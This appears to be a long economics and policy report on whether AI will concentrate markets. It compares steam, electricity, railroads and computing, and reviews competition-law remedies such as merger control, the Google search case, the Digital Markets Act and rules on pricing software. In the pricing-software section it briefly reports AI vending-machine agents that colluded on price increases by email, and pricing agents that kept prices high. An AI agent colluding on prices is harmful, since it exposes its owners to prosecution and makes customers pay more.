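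National concentration can rise while local competition increases. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent bookshop. The national concentration index is 1,000, and the index in each town is 10,000. A chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales. The national index rises to 2,750, but the index in each town falls to 5,000 because customers can now choose between two shops.

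Profits don't show a century of growing market power either. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in net income as a share of sales. The ratio collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and has risen slightly since. But an average over all firms could hide high profits at a few leading ones, and the study doesn't measure market power.

### Steam and the mills

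Economists can't isolate the effect of any one technology from the century-long record, so they compare places where the technology was cheap with places where it was expensive.

In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied the adoption of steam power in American flour and lumber mills. They digitised all the surviving mill records from the manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880, about 80,000 entries in 689 counties, and matched mills by hand from one census to the next. Mills in counties with little water power had more reason to adopt steam. Within a county, steam mills and water mills competed directly because they bought the same materials and sold the same products.

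Steam was about four times as common in new mills as in water mills that had survived from the previous census. The rates were 29% and 8% at first, and both rose by more than half over the period. The gap existed mainly because owners of water mills had already spent money on dams, millponds and wheels that they could not easily resell.

As a simplified example, suppose a water wheel costs $1,500, a steam engine costs $2,000, and steam would save a large mill $300 a year. A newcomer pays $500 extra for steam and recovers it in under two years. A mill that already has a wheel must pay the whole $2,000, which takes almost seven years to recover.

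Switching costs continued to slow the spread of steam even though only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Many new mills were small, and one that would save only $20 a year from steam sensibly bought a water wheel. If it later grew large enough to save $300 a year, it faced the same $2,000 cost as the mills it had replaced. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in".

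They estimate that switching from water to steam cost a mill about two months of revenue. In their simulations, steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 if water mills can switch at no cost and in 1877 if they can never switch. Actual adoption was roughly halfway between the two, so switching costs probably delayed steam by closer to one decade than two.

Steam power exposed existing mills to new competition instead of entrenching the market leaders. Hornbeck and colleagues found that between 1850 and 1860, the number of mills grew 22% more in counties with one standard deviation less water power. New mills also opened at a higher rate in those counties, and old ones were less likely to survive. In the simulations, the mills operating when steam arrived lost value overall, because the added competition reduced their value by more than the option to use steam increased it.

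### Electricity and the factory

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity supplied 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and 80% in 1930. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of why the benefits seemed to take so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts and belts carried the power to each machine, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. A factory that replaced its engine with one large electric motor kept that layout. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor in the order of the work, which eventually made assembly lines possible.

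*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) disputes the claim that factory redesign had to be slow. It compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in cities near hydroelectric plants and cities farther away. By 1920, productivity in the power-intensive industries, relative to the others, had risen about 10% more in cities within 70 kilometres of a plant than in cities farther away. Factories near the plants began to change their equipment and mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. The familiar long delay reappeared when the researchers compared industries without regard to location, so much of the national delay may have come from waiting for cheap power.

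Better-funded factories had an advantage at first. In North Carolina, factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. According to a summary of Damron's paper, incorporated factories were more likely to electrify, which suggests that access to capital mattered.

But cheap power from the grid also removed one of the main advantages of size. *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality* (Reichardt, 2025) reports that a 50-horsepower steam engine cost about as much each year, before fuel, as three or four unskilled workers. The equivalent cost for an electric motor running on purchased power was nearly 200 times lower. In the illustration below, steam costs $2,000 a year plus 10 cents per unit of output, while purchased electricity costs $10 a year plus 30 cents per unit.

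| | Workshop making 2,000 units | Factory making 50,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Power cost per unit with steam | $1.10 | $0.14 |
| Power cost per unit with purchased electricity | $0.31 | $0.30 |

If steam is the only source of power, the factory's advantage is 96 cents per unit. Once the workshop can buy electricity, the advantage falls to about 17 cents, even though the factory keeps its steam engine.

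Reichardt tested this with American data from 1850 to 1950, using coal deposits and potential hydropower to separate the effect of each technology from other causes of growth. A 10% increase in steam capacity made the average establishment about 11% larger, while a 10% increase in electric power made it about 4% smaller. The effects differed because steam had high fixed costs and electricity did not, even though the two technologies did much the same job.

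Manufacturing as a whole still became more concentrated. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the 100 largest manufacturers' share of assets rose from around 20% in 1909 to more than 50% by the 1970s. The two findings are compatible, since one company can own many small factories and electricity was only one of several influences. But cheap electricity did not reverse the trend toward concentration, which is a reason not to assume that cheap AI will.

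Existing market structure also affected who benefited. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electrification raised both output and employment where firms had been small, but raised productivity without employment growth where firms had been large. They argue that large firms faced less pressure to pass on the savings, so they raised their markups instead of expanding. They infer this explanation from jobs, output and a model of pricing, so it is less certain than the productivity gain.

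### Computing and superstar firms

Concentration in services and retail rose after the 1970s, while computers were spreading. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor and colleagues, 2020) is among the papers that documented this rise. Ma and colleagues summarise this research as showing that the largest firms have taken a growing share of output in many American industries since about 1980.

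A superstar firm is one so productive that it can serve a large part of its market with relatively few workers. Suppose superstars pay 50% of their income to workers and ordinary firms pay 70%. If the superstars' share of the market grows from 20% to 60%, labour's share of all income falls from 66% to 58%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays. On this account, concentration could rise because customers moved to more productive firms.

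Proprietary software may be one reason some firms became so much better. Suppose a retailer with 1,000 stores spends $50 million a year on its own stock-control system, or $50,000 per store. A rival with 50 stores would have to spend $1 million per store to match it. If a software company rented out an equally good system for $20,000 per store, the large retailer would lose that advantage. A firm that builds its own software takes on a large fixed cost, as it would with a steam engine, while a firm that rents software pays for what it uses, as it would with electricity from the grid. Kwon and colleagues cite James Bessen (2020) among the studies that attribute rising concentration to technology and economies of scale.

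Other economists blame weak competition policy. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* describes the work of a group at New York University, who found that concentration and profits had not risen in Europe as they had in the United States. European firms use much the same technology, so the group argued that lobbying and weaker enforcement in America explained the difference.

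Ma and colleagues found that, over a longer period, concentration also rose in Germany, France, Switzerland, Denmark and Austria, which undermines part of this argument. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they measured the size of firms across whole economies, while the New York group focused on barriers to entry, prices and profits, and European firms could keep growing larger and still compete hard.

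Technology explains the long trend in American concentration better than lax antitrust enforcement does. BFI reports no significant relationship between concentration and the number of cases the Department of Justice filed or the budget of its antitrust division. These measures are crude, because a strict law can deter mergers without any cases, and a single case can transform an industry, as the one that broke up the Bell telephone system did. Still, it is hard to see why lax enforcement would have favoured large manufacturers before 1970 and large retailers afterwards. Weak policy may, however, have allowed some recent market leaders to use their size to raise prices.

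### Railroads and what happens after a crash

Most of the evidence so far concerns firms that used a technology. The companies that supplied power and transport became concentrated in a different way, often through booms and busts. Drawing on the example of railroads, Wheeler warns that a crash could make the leading AI firms bigger unless regulators act first.

Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in American railroad construction between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think* reports that a quarter of all American and British railroads ended up in receivership. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track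 by the early 1900s. J.P. Morgan's syndicate had reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway.

A national concentration index can understate the power a railroad had over local customers. If the seven railroad groups were of equal size, they would add only about 635 points to the index, but a farmer in a town with one line still had no other railroad to use.

Telecommunications followed a similar path a century later. Carriers that had laid fibre in the 1990s went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, larger companies bought their networks, and by the mid-2000s a few companies controlled most broadband.

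Electricity fits Wheeler's warning less well. EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)* reports that the number of private electric systems grew from about 2,800 in 1900 to 6,500 in 1920, and that three groups controlled roughly 47% of the electricity by the early 1930s. Much of that concentration came during the boom, when holding companies could easily raise money to buy local utilities. Samuel Insull, who built one of these empires in the 1920s, lost it in the crash, along with more than $2 billion of investors' money.

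A crash can help newcomers. Suppose a railroad that cost $10 million to build sells for $3 million after going bankrupt. If investors expect a 10% return, the new owner needs a profit of $300,000 a year, while the old one needed $1 million, so the new owner can charge less. Whether the industry becomes more concentrated depends on who has the cash to buy during the crash.

In AI, that would probably be the largest technology companies. Fortune notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of the boom out of their profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have smaller revenues and need outside investors. A crash that scared off those investors would hurt the independent developers first. Kshirsagar says AI chips last one to three years, while rails and power stations lasted for decades. A newcomer who bought a bankrupt data centre cheaply would soon have to replace the chips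 at full price.

Open-weight models are an exception, because they remain usable if their developer fails. They also become outdated, but this would happen more slowly if a crash slowed the whole industry.

### Suppliers and users

Other businesses benefited even when suppliers were concentrated. Kshirsagar argues that the owners of railroads, power stations and fibre networks captured only part of the value they created. When a railroad reached an Iowa farm, the farmer could specialise in the best crop for a distant market and buy machinery to grow more of it. The railroad charged for carrying the grain, but farmers kept most of the additional value.

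Kshirsagar gives three reasons. The suppliers charged for weight, kilowatt-hours or bandwidth, often under rules that limited their prices. They could see little of what customers did with the service. And they lacked the skills or the legal freedom to go into farming, manufacturing or online retail themselves.

The table sets the outcome for suppliers beside the outcome for users.

| Technology | Suppliers | Firms that used it |
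|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Mostly local equipment makers | Larger establishments, with newcomers replacing many old mills |
| Railroads | Seven groups with two-thirds of the track | Farmers kept much of the gain |
| Electricity | Three groups with about 47% of supply | Smaller establishments, but no fall in overall concentration |
| Computing and the internet | A handful of broadband carriers | Rising concentration in services and trade |

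Every mill that wanted steam power had to buy its own engine, and this fixed cost favoured large mills. Electricity moved the fixed cost to the power station. That favoured large electricity suppliers but let a small workshop buy as little power as it needed.

Computing fits this pattern less well, since carriers and many of the industries that used their networks both became concentrated. According to the proprietary software account, this happened because bandwidth was cheap for everyone, but the systems that large retailers built on it were expensive.

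Renting an AI model resembles buying electricity, because the developer pays for the training and a small haulier pays only for what it uses. By this comparison, the supply of AI should become more concentrated than the industries that use it. The prediction weakens if a firm needs its own expensive system of data, software and specialists to get good results from the rented model. The result of Meng and Chen's model also depended on whether firms need such a system.

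### Where AI differs from earlier technologies

Kshirsagar doubts that AI's users will keep as much of the gain as farmers and factories did. Unlike power companies, AI suppliers can see how customers use their product, and some, such as Microsoft and Google, already sell software that competes with those customers. No regulator caps AI suppliers' prices.

This argument is weakest on prices. Charging by the token is much like charging by the kilowatt-hour, and competition can hold prices down where no regulator does, as it has for AI models so far. Kshirsagar also describes Anthropic as a junior partner of Amazon, but Anthropic has since entered the top ten in cloud computing. The concern about visibility and direct competition is stronger because it applies even when prices are low.

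A utility also could not give one manufacturer a better kind of electricity than its rival had, because a kilowatt-hour did the same work in every factory. An AI developer, by contrast, can reserve its best model for selected customers or its own products. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to a market where everyone can buy the leading models than to one where access is restricted.

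Planning may be the biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies. A steam engine could turn a millstone, but the miller still decided what to charge and whether to build a second mill. People also had to manage the companies that grew up around the machine, and Adam Smith had thought large companies impossible to govern well. In 1916 Lenin saw rapid concentration as a basic feature of capitalism, and he came to believe that economies of scale would let one giant firm run the Soviet Union. Large companies have done far better than Smith expected, but no market economy has come close to being run by a single firm.

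Ma and colleagues suggest in a 2024 draft that technology may have made large organisations more workable by easing what Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge problem, the difficulty of bringing scattered local knowledge to one central planner. AI agents that gather information and coordinate work would directly address this problem. In Imas and colleagues' model, that could remove the limit on a firm's size.

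The largest firms' steady share of employment can support either side of this argument. The share may have stopped at half of all workers because large numbers of people are hard to manage, in which case a firm that grows by adding AI agents might not face the same limit. Or it may have stopped there because machines reduced these firms' need for workers, as the automation account implies. The share would then be weak evidence of how large a firm can become before coordination fails. A study of how management costs changed as firms automated could help separate the two explanations.

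AI is also spreading faster than steam or electricity did. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two technologies that half of all firms eventually adopt. The one with high fixed costs took 16 years to approach that level, while the one with low fixed costs reached it in its first year. They class large language models among the technologies that small firms can adopt without a large investment. Redesigning a business around AI may take longer than buying access to a model, just as redesigning a factory took longer than installing a motor.

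Even when a technology is adopted quickly, its effect on concentration may take a long time to appear. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, the top 1% of American manufacturers increased their share of their industry's assets by about 18 percentage points, or less than half a point a year. At that pace, the share would have risen by less than two points in the four years since ChatGPT's release. A change that small would be easy to miss, even if it were the start of another forty-year rise.

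## Competition law and what past interventions achieved

Governments have tried to limit the power of dominant firms for more than a century, and they have five main tools. They can block mergers, stop a leading firm from shutting rivals out, make it share data or technology, split it into separate businesses, or restrict the software that sets prices. Each tool acts on a different cause of concentration. Researchers have measured the results of very few interventions.

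### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control can keep potential rivals independent before a market has tipped. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year from a coding assistant, and a start-up has a better design but almost no sales. If the start-up stays independent, it will earn $20 million a year and the incumbent's profit will fall to $60 million. The incumbent therefore gains $40 million a year by removing the start-up, which is worth only $20 million a year to its founders. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between those values, even if the incumbent then closes the start-up. Economists call it a killer acquisition when a company buys a potential rival to shut it down.

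The concentration index is a poor guide to such deals. If an incumbent with 60% of the market buys a start-up with 0.5%, the purchase adds 60 points to the index, which is below the 100 points at which US agencies begin to presume harm. On 7 December, the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines that are meant to address this problem. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the guidelines contain the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions and will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The guidelines also create an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals that involve research projects and innovative start-ups.

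AI companies can also combine without merging. A cloud company can invest billions in a developer, supply most of its computing and resell its models without buying a controlling stake. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger powers, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

The effectiveness of merger control is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a start-up would have become if regulators had made the opposite decision about its sale. Over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed, 95% of them without conditions. Either very few of those deals were harmful or the Commission approved harmful ones under the old guidelines.

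The main burden of merger control falls on founders and their investors, who often hope to sell to a large company. ITIF (2026), a US technology-policy think tank, argues that merger challenges can deter venture capital and slow the spread of technology. Given Europe's high approval rates, the deterrent there has probably been small so far, although the figures exclude deals that companies abandoned or never proposed.

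### Rules against shutting rivals out

In August 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, on terms that excluded its rivals. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) puts these payments at $26 billion a year. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022.

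The court found that default placement brought Google more searches, which gave it more data to improve its results, and better results attracted more searches. Google spent some of the resulting advertising revenue on the next round of default contracts, the court also found. The payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, and venture capitalists came to treat search as a "no fly zone".

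There is some evidence that defaults can affect the quality of a rival's product. Microsoft's Bing is the default search engine in the Edge browser on Windows computers, and the court found that the extra searches had helped Bing become nearly as good as Google on those computers. But Microsoft's share of search remains small, so nearly matching Google on one kind of device has not been enough to win Bing many users elsewhere.

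The court banned the exclusive terms and extended the ban to Google's generative AI products, so that Google could not repeat the method with chatbots. It also concluded that the ban alone would not restore competition, because Google would keep the scale it had already gained. Rules against exclusion should therefore work better in AI, where firms are still overtaking one another, than they have in search.

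The main drawback of competition law is that it can punish hard competition that benefits customers. A default payment may shut out a rival search engine and also make phones cheaper. The judge in the Google search case refused to ban all such payments for this kind of reason. He could not predict whether a ban would harm phone makers, browser developers and their customers, but he thought the risk was enough reason not to impose one. The Department of Justice has appealed against that refusal because Google can still outbid everyone else for the default position.

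European law is moving in a similar direction and meeting similar objections. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) explains that the draft of September's guidelines would have let the European Commission presume harm from five kinds of conduct. The Commission softened this approach after heavy criticism. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that exclusive dealing is still presumed harmful unless the dominant firm rebuts the presumption. The guidelines have applied since 10 October. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that they still give the Commission considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition has become illegal.

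The section on refusal to supply may be the most important part of the guidelines for AI. The European Commission applies a very strict test when a dominant firm refuses to share something it developed solely for its own use. The company seeking access must have no real substitute, and even an inferior substitute normally counts against it. The refusal must also be capable of eliminating all effective competition from that company. Where intellectual property is involved, the refusal must usually also prevent a new product that customers might want.

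Suppose a dominant developer keeps its best model for its own coding assistant and refuses to let a rival assistant use it. The rival would probably lose a competition case under the strict test, because it could build on another developer's model or an open-weight one. If the developer already sells the model to some companies, the strict test would probably not protect it, because it did not develop the model solely for its own use. A dominant developer therefore has a legal reason to keep its best model entirely in-house. This is also the arrangement most likely to lengthen its lead, because no rival could use the model for its own research.

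None of this applies to a developer that is not dominant. The leading supplier to large companies received about 40% of their spending in 2025, roughly the share at which the Commission starts to consider dominance plausible.

### The Bell patents

The best-measured remedy is a 1956 consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) between the US government and the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones. The government had accused Bell of foreclosing the market for telephone equipment. Bell made its own equipment, so other manufacturers struggled to find customers. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, by Schnitzer, Watzinger and colleagues, the decree left Bell an integrated monopolist but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

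In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, the published version of the same study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. They compared later citations of those patents with citations of closely matched patents from other companies, which the decree did not affect. Electronics was growing quickly anyway, so a simple count of later inventions that built on Bell's work would have overstated the decree's effect. For example, if citations of Bell's patents rose by 40% and citations of the matched patents by 20%, the increase attributed to the decree would be only about 17% (1.4 divided by 1.2 is about 1.17).

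Those two growth rates are invented, but 17% is the estimate in the Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) working paper. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase, which fits the idea that a dominant firm's patents keep small newcomers out. This is about as good as evidence on antitrust remedies gets. However, the estimate assumes that Bell's patents and the matched ones would have followed similar paths without the decree, and it doesn't directly measure effects on prices.

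The decree produced no lasting increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the case was about. Other manufacturers could now use Bell's patented inventions to build better telephone switches, but they were still shut out of most of the market because Bell ran most of the telephones and made its own switches.

A similar remedy in AI could also help other industries more than rival developers. If a court made a dominant developer open its technology, hospitals, hauliers and software makers could all build on it. A rival developer would gain less if the dominant one also controlled the cloud computing or phones that the rival needed to reach customers. The remedy would also be harder to carry out than it was with Bell, whose patents were already public and which only had to stop charging for them. AI laboratories keep most of their methods secret, so a court would first have to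 make them disclose those methods.

The usual objection to compulsory sharing is that firms will invest less if they expect to have to share the results. The Bell decree limited this problem by covering patents that already existed, including those on the transistor, so it could not reduce the investment behind them. But any other company that expected similar treatment after seeing the decree had a little less reason to invest.

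### Giving search data to AI companies

The Google search case is the largest current test of compulsory sharing, and it covers AI companies as well as search engines. The table lists the main measures the court considered.

| Measure | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Ban on all payments for default placement | Refused, but the judge may reconsider |
| End to exclusive contracts | Ordered, including for generative AI products |
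| Data from Google's search index | A single copy of certain data |
| Data on how people use search | Ordered for certain data |
| Google's search results | Google must supply them to competitors for five years |
| Google's text adverts in search | Google must supply them to competitors for five years |

To receive any of this, a company must show that it plans to invest and compete in search, and it must meet security and privacy standards. Generative AI companies can qualify. Winston & Strawn (2025) point out that generative AI was virtually absent when the case began in 2020 but had become central by the 2025 remedies hearing. The judge described it as a potential threat to Google's dominance.

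The court tried to limit the damage to incentives. Google does not have to hand over data that are largely a product of its own engineering, and competitors must pay for what they receive. In the first year, a competitor such as a chatbot can use Google's results for no more than 40% of its searches and must answer the rest by itself or through another supplier. The limit falls after that, which gives competitors a reason to build their own indexes.

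It is too early to tell whether this remedy works. The judgment dates from December 2025 and lasts six years. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May the judge declined to suspend the sharing duties during the appeal, partly because sharing was still months away. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral argument as early as 9 December. Meanwhile, Google has told the lower court that the government's detailed proposals go beyond the judge's order.

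Even if the remedy works well, it will address only one source of a lead in AI, which is access to data. Search data should help a chatbot find current information on the web, but Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data are the main source of improvement in the underlying models. The judgment also does not provide small developers with chips, researchers or money for training.

### Phones and cloud computing in Europe

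The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without the European Commission having to prove that they have abused their position. On 16 July the Commission issued two binding decisions that apply these duties to Google and AI. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own Gemini has, and must give rival search engines data that only Google can collect at scale.

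The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* list 11 Android features that Google must open to other developers free of charge. Google must also share anonymised search data on fair terms, and providers of chatbots with search functions are eligible to receive it. The data sharing starts in January 2027, and users should see the Android changes from July 2027, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026).

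Access to the phone could matter a lot for agents that carry out long plans. An assistant that can read a calendar, send a message and make a payment can organise a trip, while one without that access can only suggest an itinerary. If only Gemini had the access, people might choose it even when another model planned better. The duty directly addresses this advantage. One drawback is that a badly made or dishonest assistant could misuse the same access, although users can still refuse permission for any feature.

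The Digital Markets Act's record in search is not very encouraging. Google has had to comply with it since March 2024 and still has about 90% of the European search market. PPC Land cites a University of Antwerp analysis from July which found that the act's remedies had shifted roughly six million users, a little over 1% of the EU's population. The new data-sharing requirement goes further than the earlier measures and may do better, but giving people a choice does little if most of them choose the same product as before.

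On 8 December the European Commission extended the Digital Markets Act to cloud computing, designating Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). They have six months to comply. They must make it easier for customers to move data and to switch between the software services that run on their clouds (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). A gatekeeper that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

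These duties aim to lower the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose a rival cloud would save an insurer $1 million a year, but moving its data and rewriting its software would cost $5 million. The insurer would need five years to recover that cost, so it will probably stay. If the new duties cut the cost to $1 million, the insurer would recover it in a year. Its existing supplier may then have to lower its price to keep the insurer as a customer, so the insurer could benefit without moving.

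The Commission would have had difficulty acting against Amazon or Microsoft under ordinary competition law, because their shares of worldwide cloud spending are well below the level at which it usually finds dominance. The Digital Markets Act allowed it to rely instead on their role as gateways to business customers. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports the Commission's view that the two companies have led the market for nearly two decades. Federica Meta's *Cloud, Amazon e Microsoft diventano gatekeeper* (2026) quotes Amazon as calling its designation as a gatekeeper wrong in fact and in law and saying that it is ready to appeal. A third investigation, into whether the act suits cloud computing, is still open.

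### Splitting companies up

Separation aims to remove a company's incentive to shut out rivals, while a duty to share tries to control its behaviour. A developer with its own coding assistant may profit by slowing a rival assistant's access to its model. If it had to sell its assistant to another company, slowing the rival's access would drive away a paying customer and bring no benefit. A regulator would no longer have to check whether the rival's access was as fast as it should be.

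The failure of the Bell decree in telecommunications is indirect evidence for this approach, since Bell had to share its patents but kept its integrated business. The government later brought another case and broke up the Bell System in 1984.

However, separation can raise prices by adding a second profit margin, and it may break up engineering teams whose products depend on each other. Google's AI chips, models and phones probably work better together because one company designs them all.

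American judges have been unwilling to take the risks of breaking up large technology companies. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three recent attempts failed. One judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, and another ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but would not split the business. The Federal Trade Commission lost its case to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

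The refusals partly reflect the legal standard for break-ups. A US court can forbid illegal conduct that seems capable of having helped the monopoly. To order a break-up, it generally needs clearer evidence that the conduct created or preserved the company's market power. In the search case, the judge found a stronger connection between conduct and market power than in the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, but still thought it too weak to justify a sale of Chrome.

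### Laws on pricing software

Competitors may not agree on prices, even if AI agents make the agreement for them. The vending-machine agents that arranged price increases by email would have exposed real owners to prosecution. The law is harder to apply when agents keep prices high by watching one another without ever communicating, because both American and European law on price fixing require some kind of agreement.

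Two US states have passed laws aimed at pricing software. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California's law, AB 325, took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent action.

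These laws cover shared pricing software better than separate pricing agents. If a supplier pressures ten hotels to accept its recommended rates, California's law clearly applies. If two hauliers use separate agents that read each other's prices on public websites, the law probably doesn't apply, because there is no shared supplier, pressure or agreement. It isn't clear how a court would treat two agents that different companies built on the same foundation model.

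Another approach restricts what the software can learn. In a settlement with the Department of Justice proposed in November 2025, RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, agreed that any private landlord data used to train the software would be at least 12 months old. Bichler and colleagues' experiments give this approach some support, because hiding a rival's prices from the agents made a large difference. But the settlement cannot hide publicly available prices.

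European law has a possible way to act without an agreement. Several firms can hold a dominant position together if they coordinate tacitly. The European Commission looks for four conditions:

- The firms can arrive at a common understanding, such as a price that all of them will follow.
- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A firm that departs from it can expect a costly response.
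- Neither outside competitors nor customers can upset the arrangement.

According to September's guidelines, algorithms can make such coordination easier, even in complicated markets and between firms that differ in size. The Commission does not have to prove that any firm ever punished another, only that a credible threat existed. This standard would cover agents that match one another's price cuts. It would be much harder to apply to the agents in Tran and Yu's tests that charged high prices but ignored a rival's cut, although their customers pay just as much.

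Meeting all four conditions would not make the high price illegal, because firms may lawfully hold a dominant position together. The Commission would also have to show that the firms abused that position. The September guidelines cover abuses that exclude competitors, but not excessive prices, which are a separate kind of abuse. The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely enforced the law against tacit coordination.

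Regulators could go further and ban pricing agents from reacting to competitors at all, but that would also prevent ordinary competition, because a shop has to know its rival's price to undercut it. This is the main drawback of broad rules on pricing software, and it explains why the state laws concentrate on shared tools and coercion. These laws are only about a year old, so there are no good measurements yet of their effect on prices.

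### Acting early or late

The Google search case took five years from the first filing to the final judgment. Under the simple rule for how leads grow, a lead in AI could more than double in that time or shrink by two-thirds, depending on how much knowledge leaks to rivals. A court could therefore rule after the leader had become much harder to catch, or after rivals had already closed most of the gap.

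*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) makes the most careful argument for waiting to intervene. In its model, a new technology attracts many small firms with high costs. Some discover by chance how to produce on a large scale, most of the others leave, and a few large firms remain. The car industry followed this path, with two decades of heavy entry before a shakeout. The government in the model can subsidise small firms at any stage to keep the industry more competitive.

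The best time for a government to intervene depends on how much larger the successful firms become. Suppose an AI start-up loses $10 million a year but has a 5% chance each year of becoming worth $1 billion. That chance is worth $50 million a year on average, so the founders care mostly about what happens if they succeed. A policy that changes the mature industry would therefore affect their decision much more than a small subsidy now. Beraja and Buera prove that the government can wait until the industry has matured if successful firms become extremely large relative to start-ups. If the difference in size is small, start-ups care more about their current profits, and the government should spread its help more evenly over time.

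Beraja and Buera then compared the sizes of firms in 155 digital and AI industries, using data on companies that had raised venture capital. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile was 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The ratio for American carmakers was 33 when the number of firms peaked. They conclude that most AI and digital industries need less early intervention than cars did. The difference between 40 and 33 is not very large, though, and data on venture-funded companies may miss the AI businesses inside Google or Microsoft. Including those would probably raise the ratio and strengthen the case for waiting to intervene.

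The weak point is the government's commitment to do "whatever it takes" if the industry later becomes too concentrated. If the necessary subsidies are very large, the government may not keep that promise. Beraja and Buera find that it should then also give some help early, though most should still come later. The record of the American courts makes the promise harder to believe, because three attempted break-ups have failed and investors therefore have little reason to expect forceful intervention against the winner in AI.

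The Google search case offers support both for and against early intervention. A remedy designed in 2020 would have ignored generative AI, which no regulator created and which turned out to be the most serious threat to Google. The judge was more willing to let Google keep paying to be the default search engine because AI companies now had the money to compete. But the court also found that Google's contracts had let it operate without genuine competition for more than ten years, and no later remedy can give customers the competition they missed.

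ITIF calls early rules that favour certain market structures a serious policy error in innovative industries. That seems too sweeping, because the harm from acting too early varies so much between measures. An unnecessary rule on moving data between clouds would waste some engineers' time, while an unnecessary break-up may do lasting damage. The OECD advises judging AI markets by how open they remain over time, and not only by current market shares. This suggests acting early on switching costs and access to scarce inputs, which governments could do while they wait for better evidence about the harsher remedies.

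### A lead won by better planning

Competition law allows a firm to become dominant on its own merits. The European Commission's guidelines begin by accepting that a firm may do so, in particular through "its skills and abilities". Google makes the same point in its appeal, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides in that case accept the principle but disagree about whether Google's contracts were competition on the merits.

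A haulier that wins two-thirds of its region's contracts because its AI plans better routes and sets better prices has done nothing illegal. The law becomes relevant when the agent starts to protect that position by other means, such as paying customers to avoid a particular competitor. The guidelines list such payments among the kinds of conduct that can be harmful by their nature.

The owner of an AI agent could not usually escape liability by saying that nobody had told the agent to act as it did. In European law, abuse of dominance is an objective concept, so the Commission does not have to show that a dominant firm intended to harm competition. Some cases of predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out, are an exception. In those cases an authority would need evidence of a plan, and the agent's written reasoning would be an obvious source. That reasoning could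 mislead a court in either direction. In Tran and Yu's tests, for example, several models wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

American courts also match the severity of a remedy to the evidence that illegal conduct caused the firm's dominance. Suppose a developer has broken the law with a few exclusive contracts, but most of its lead comes from better models and planning. A court would probably cancel the contracts and perhaps order some sharing, and the developer would keep most of its lead. Governments need other means, such as taxes or public access to AI, to spread the gains from a lead won lawfully.

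## Sharing access to AI and the income from it

A government can let a company keep a market it won lawfully and still change who benefits. It can help everyone else use AI nearly as good as the winner's, or collect part of the winner's income and share it out.

### Public computers and free models

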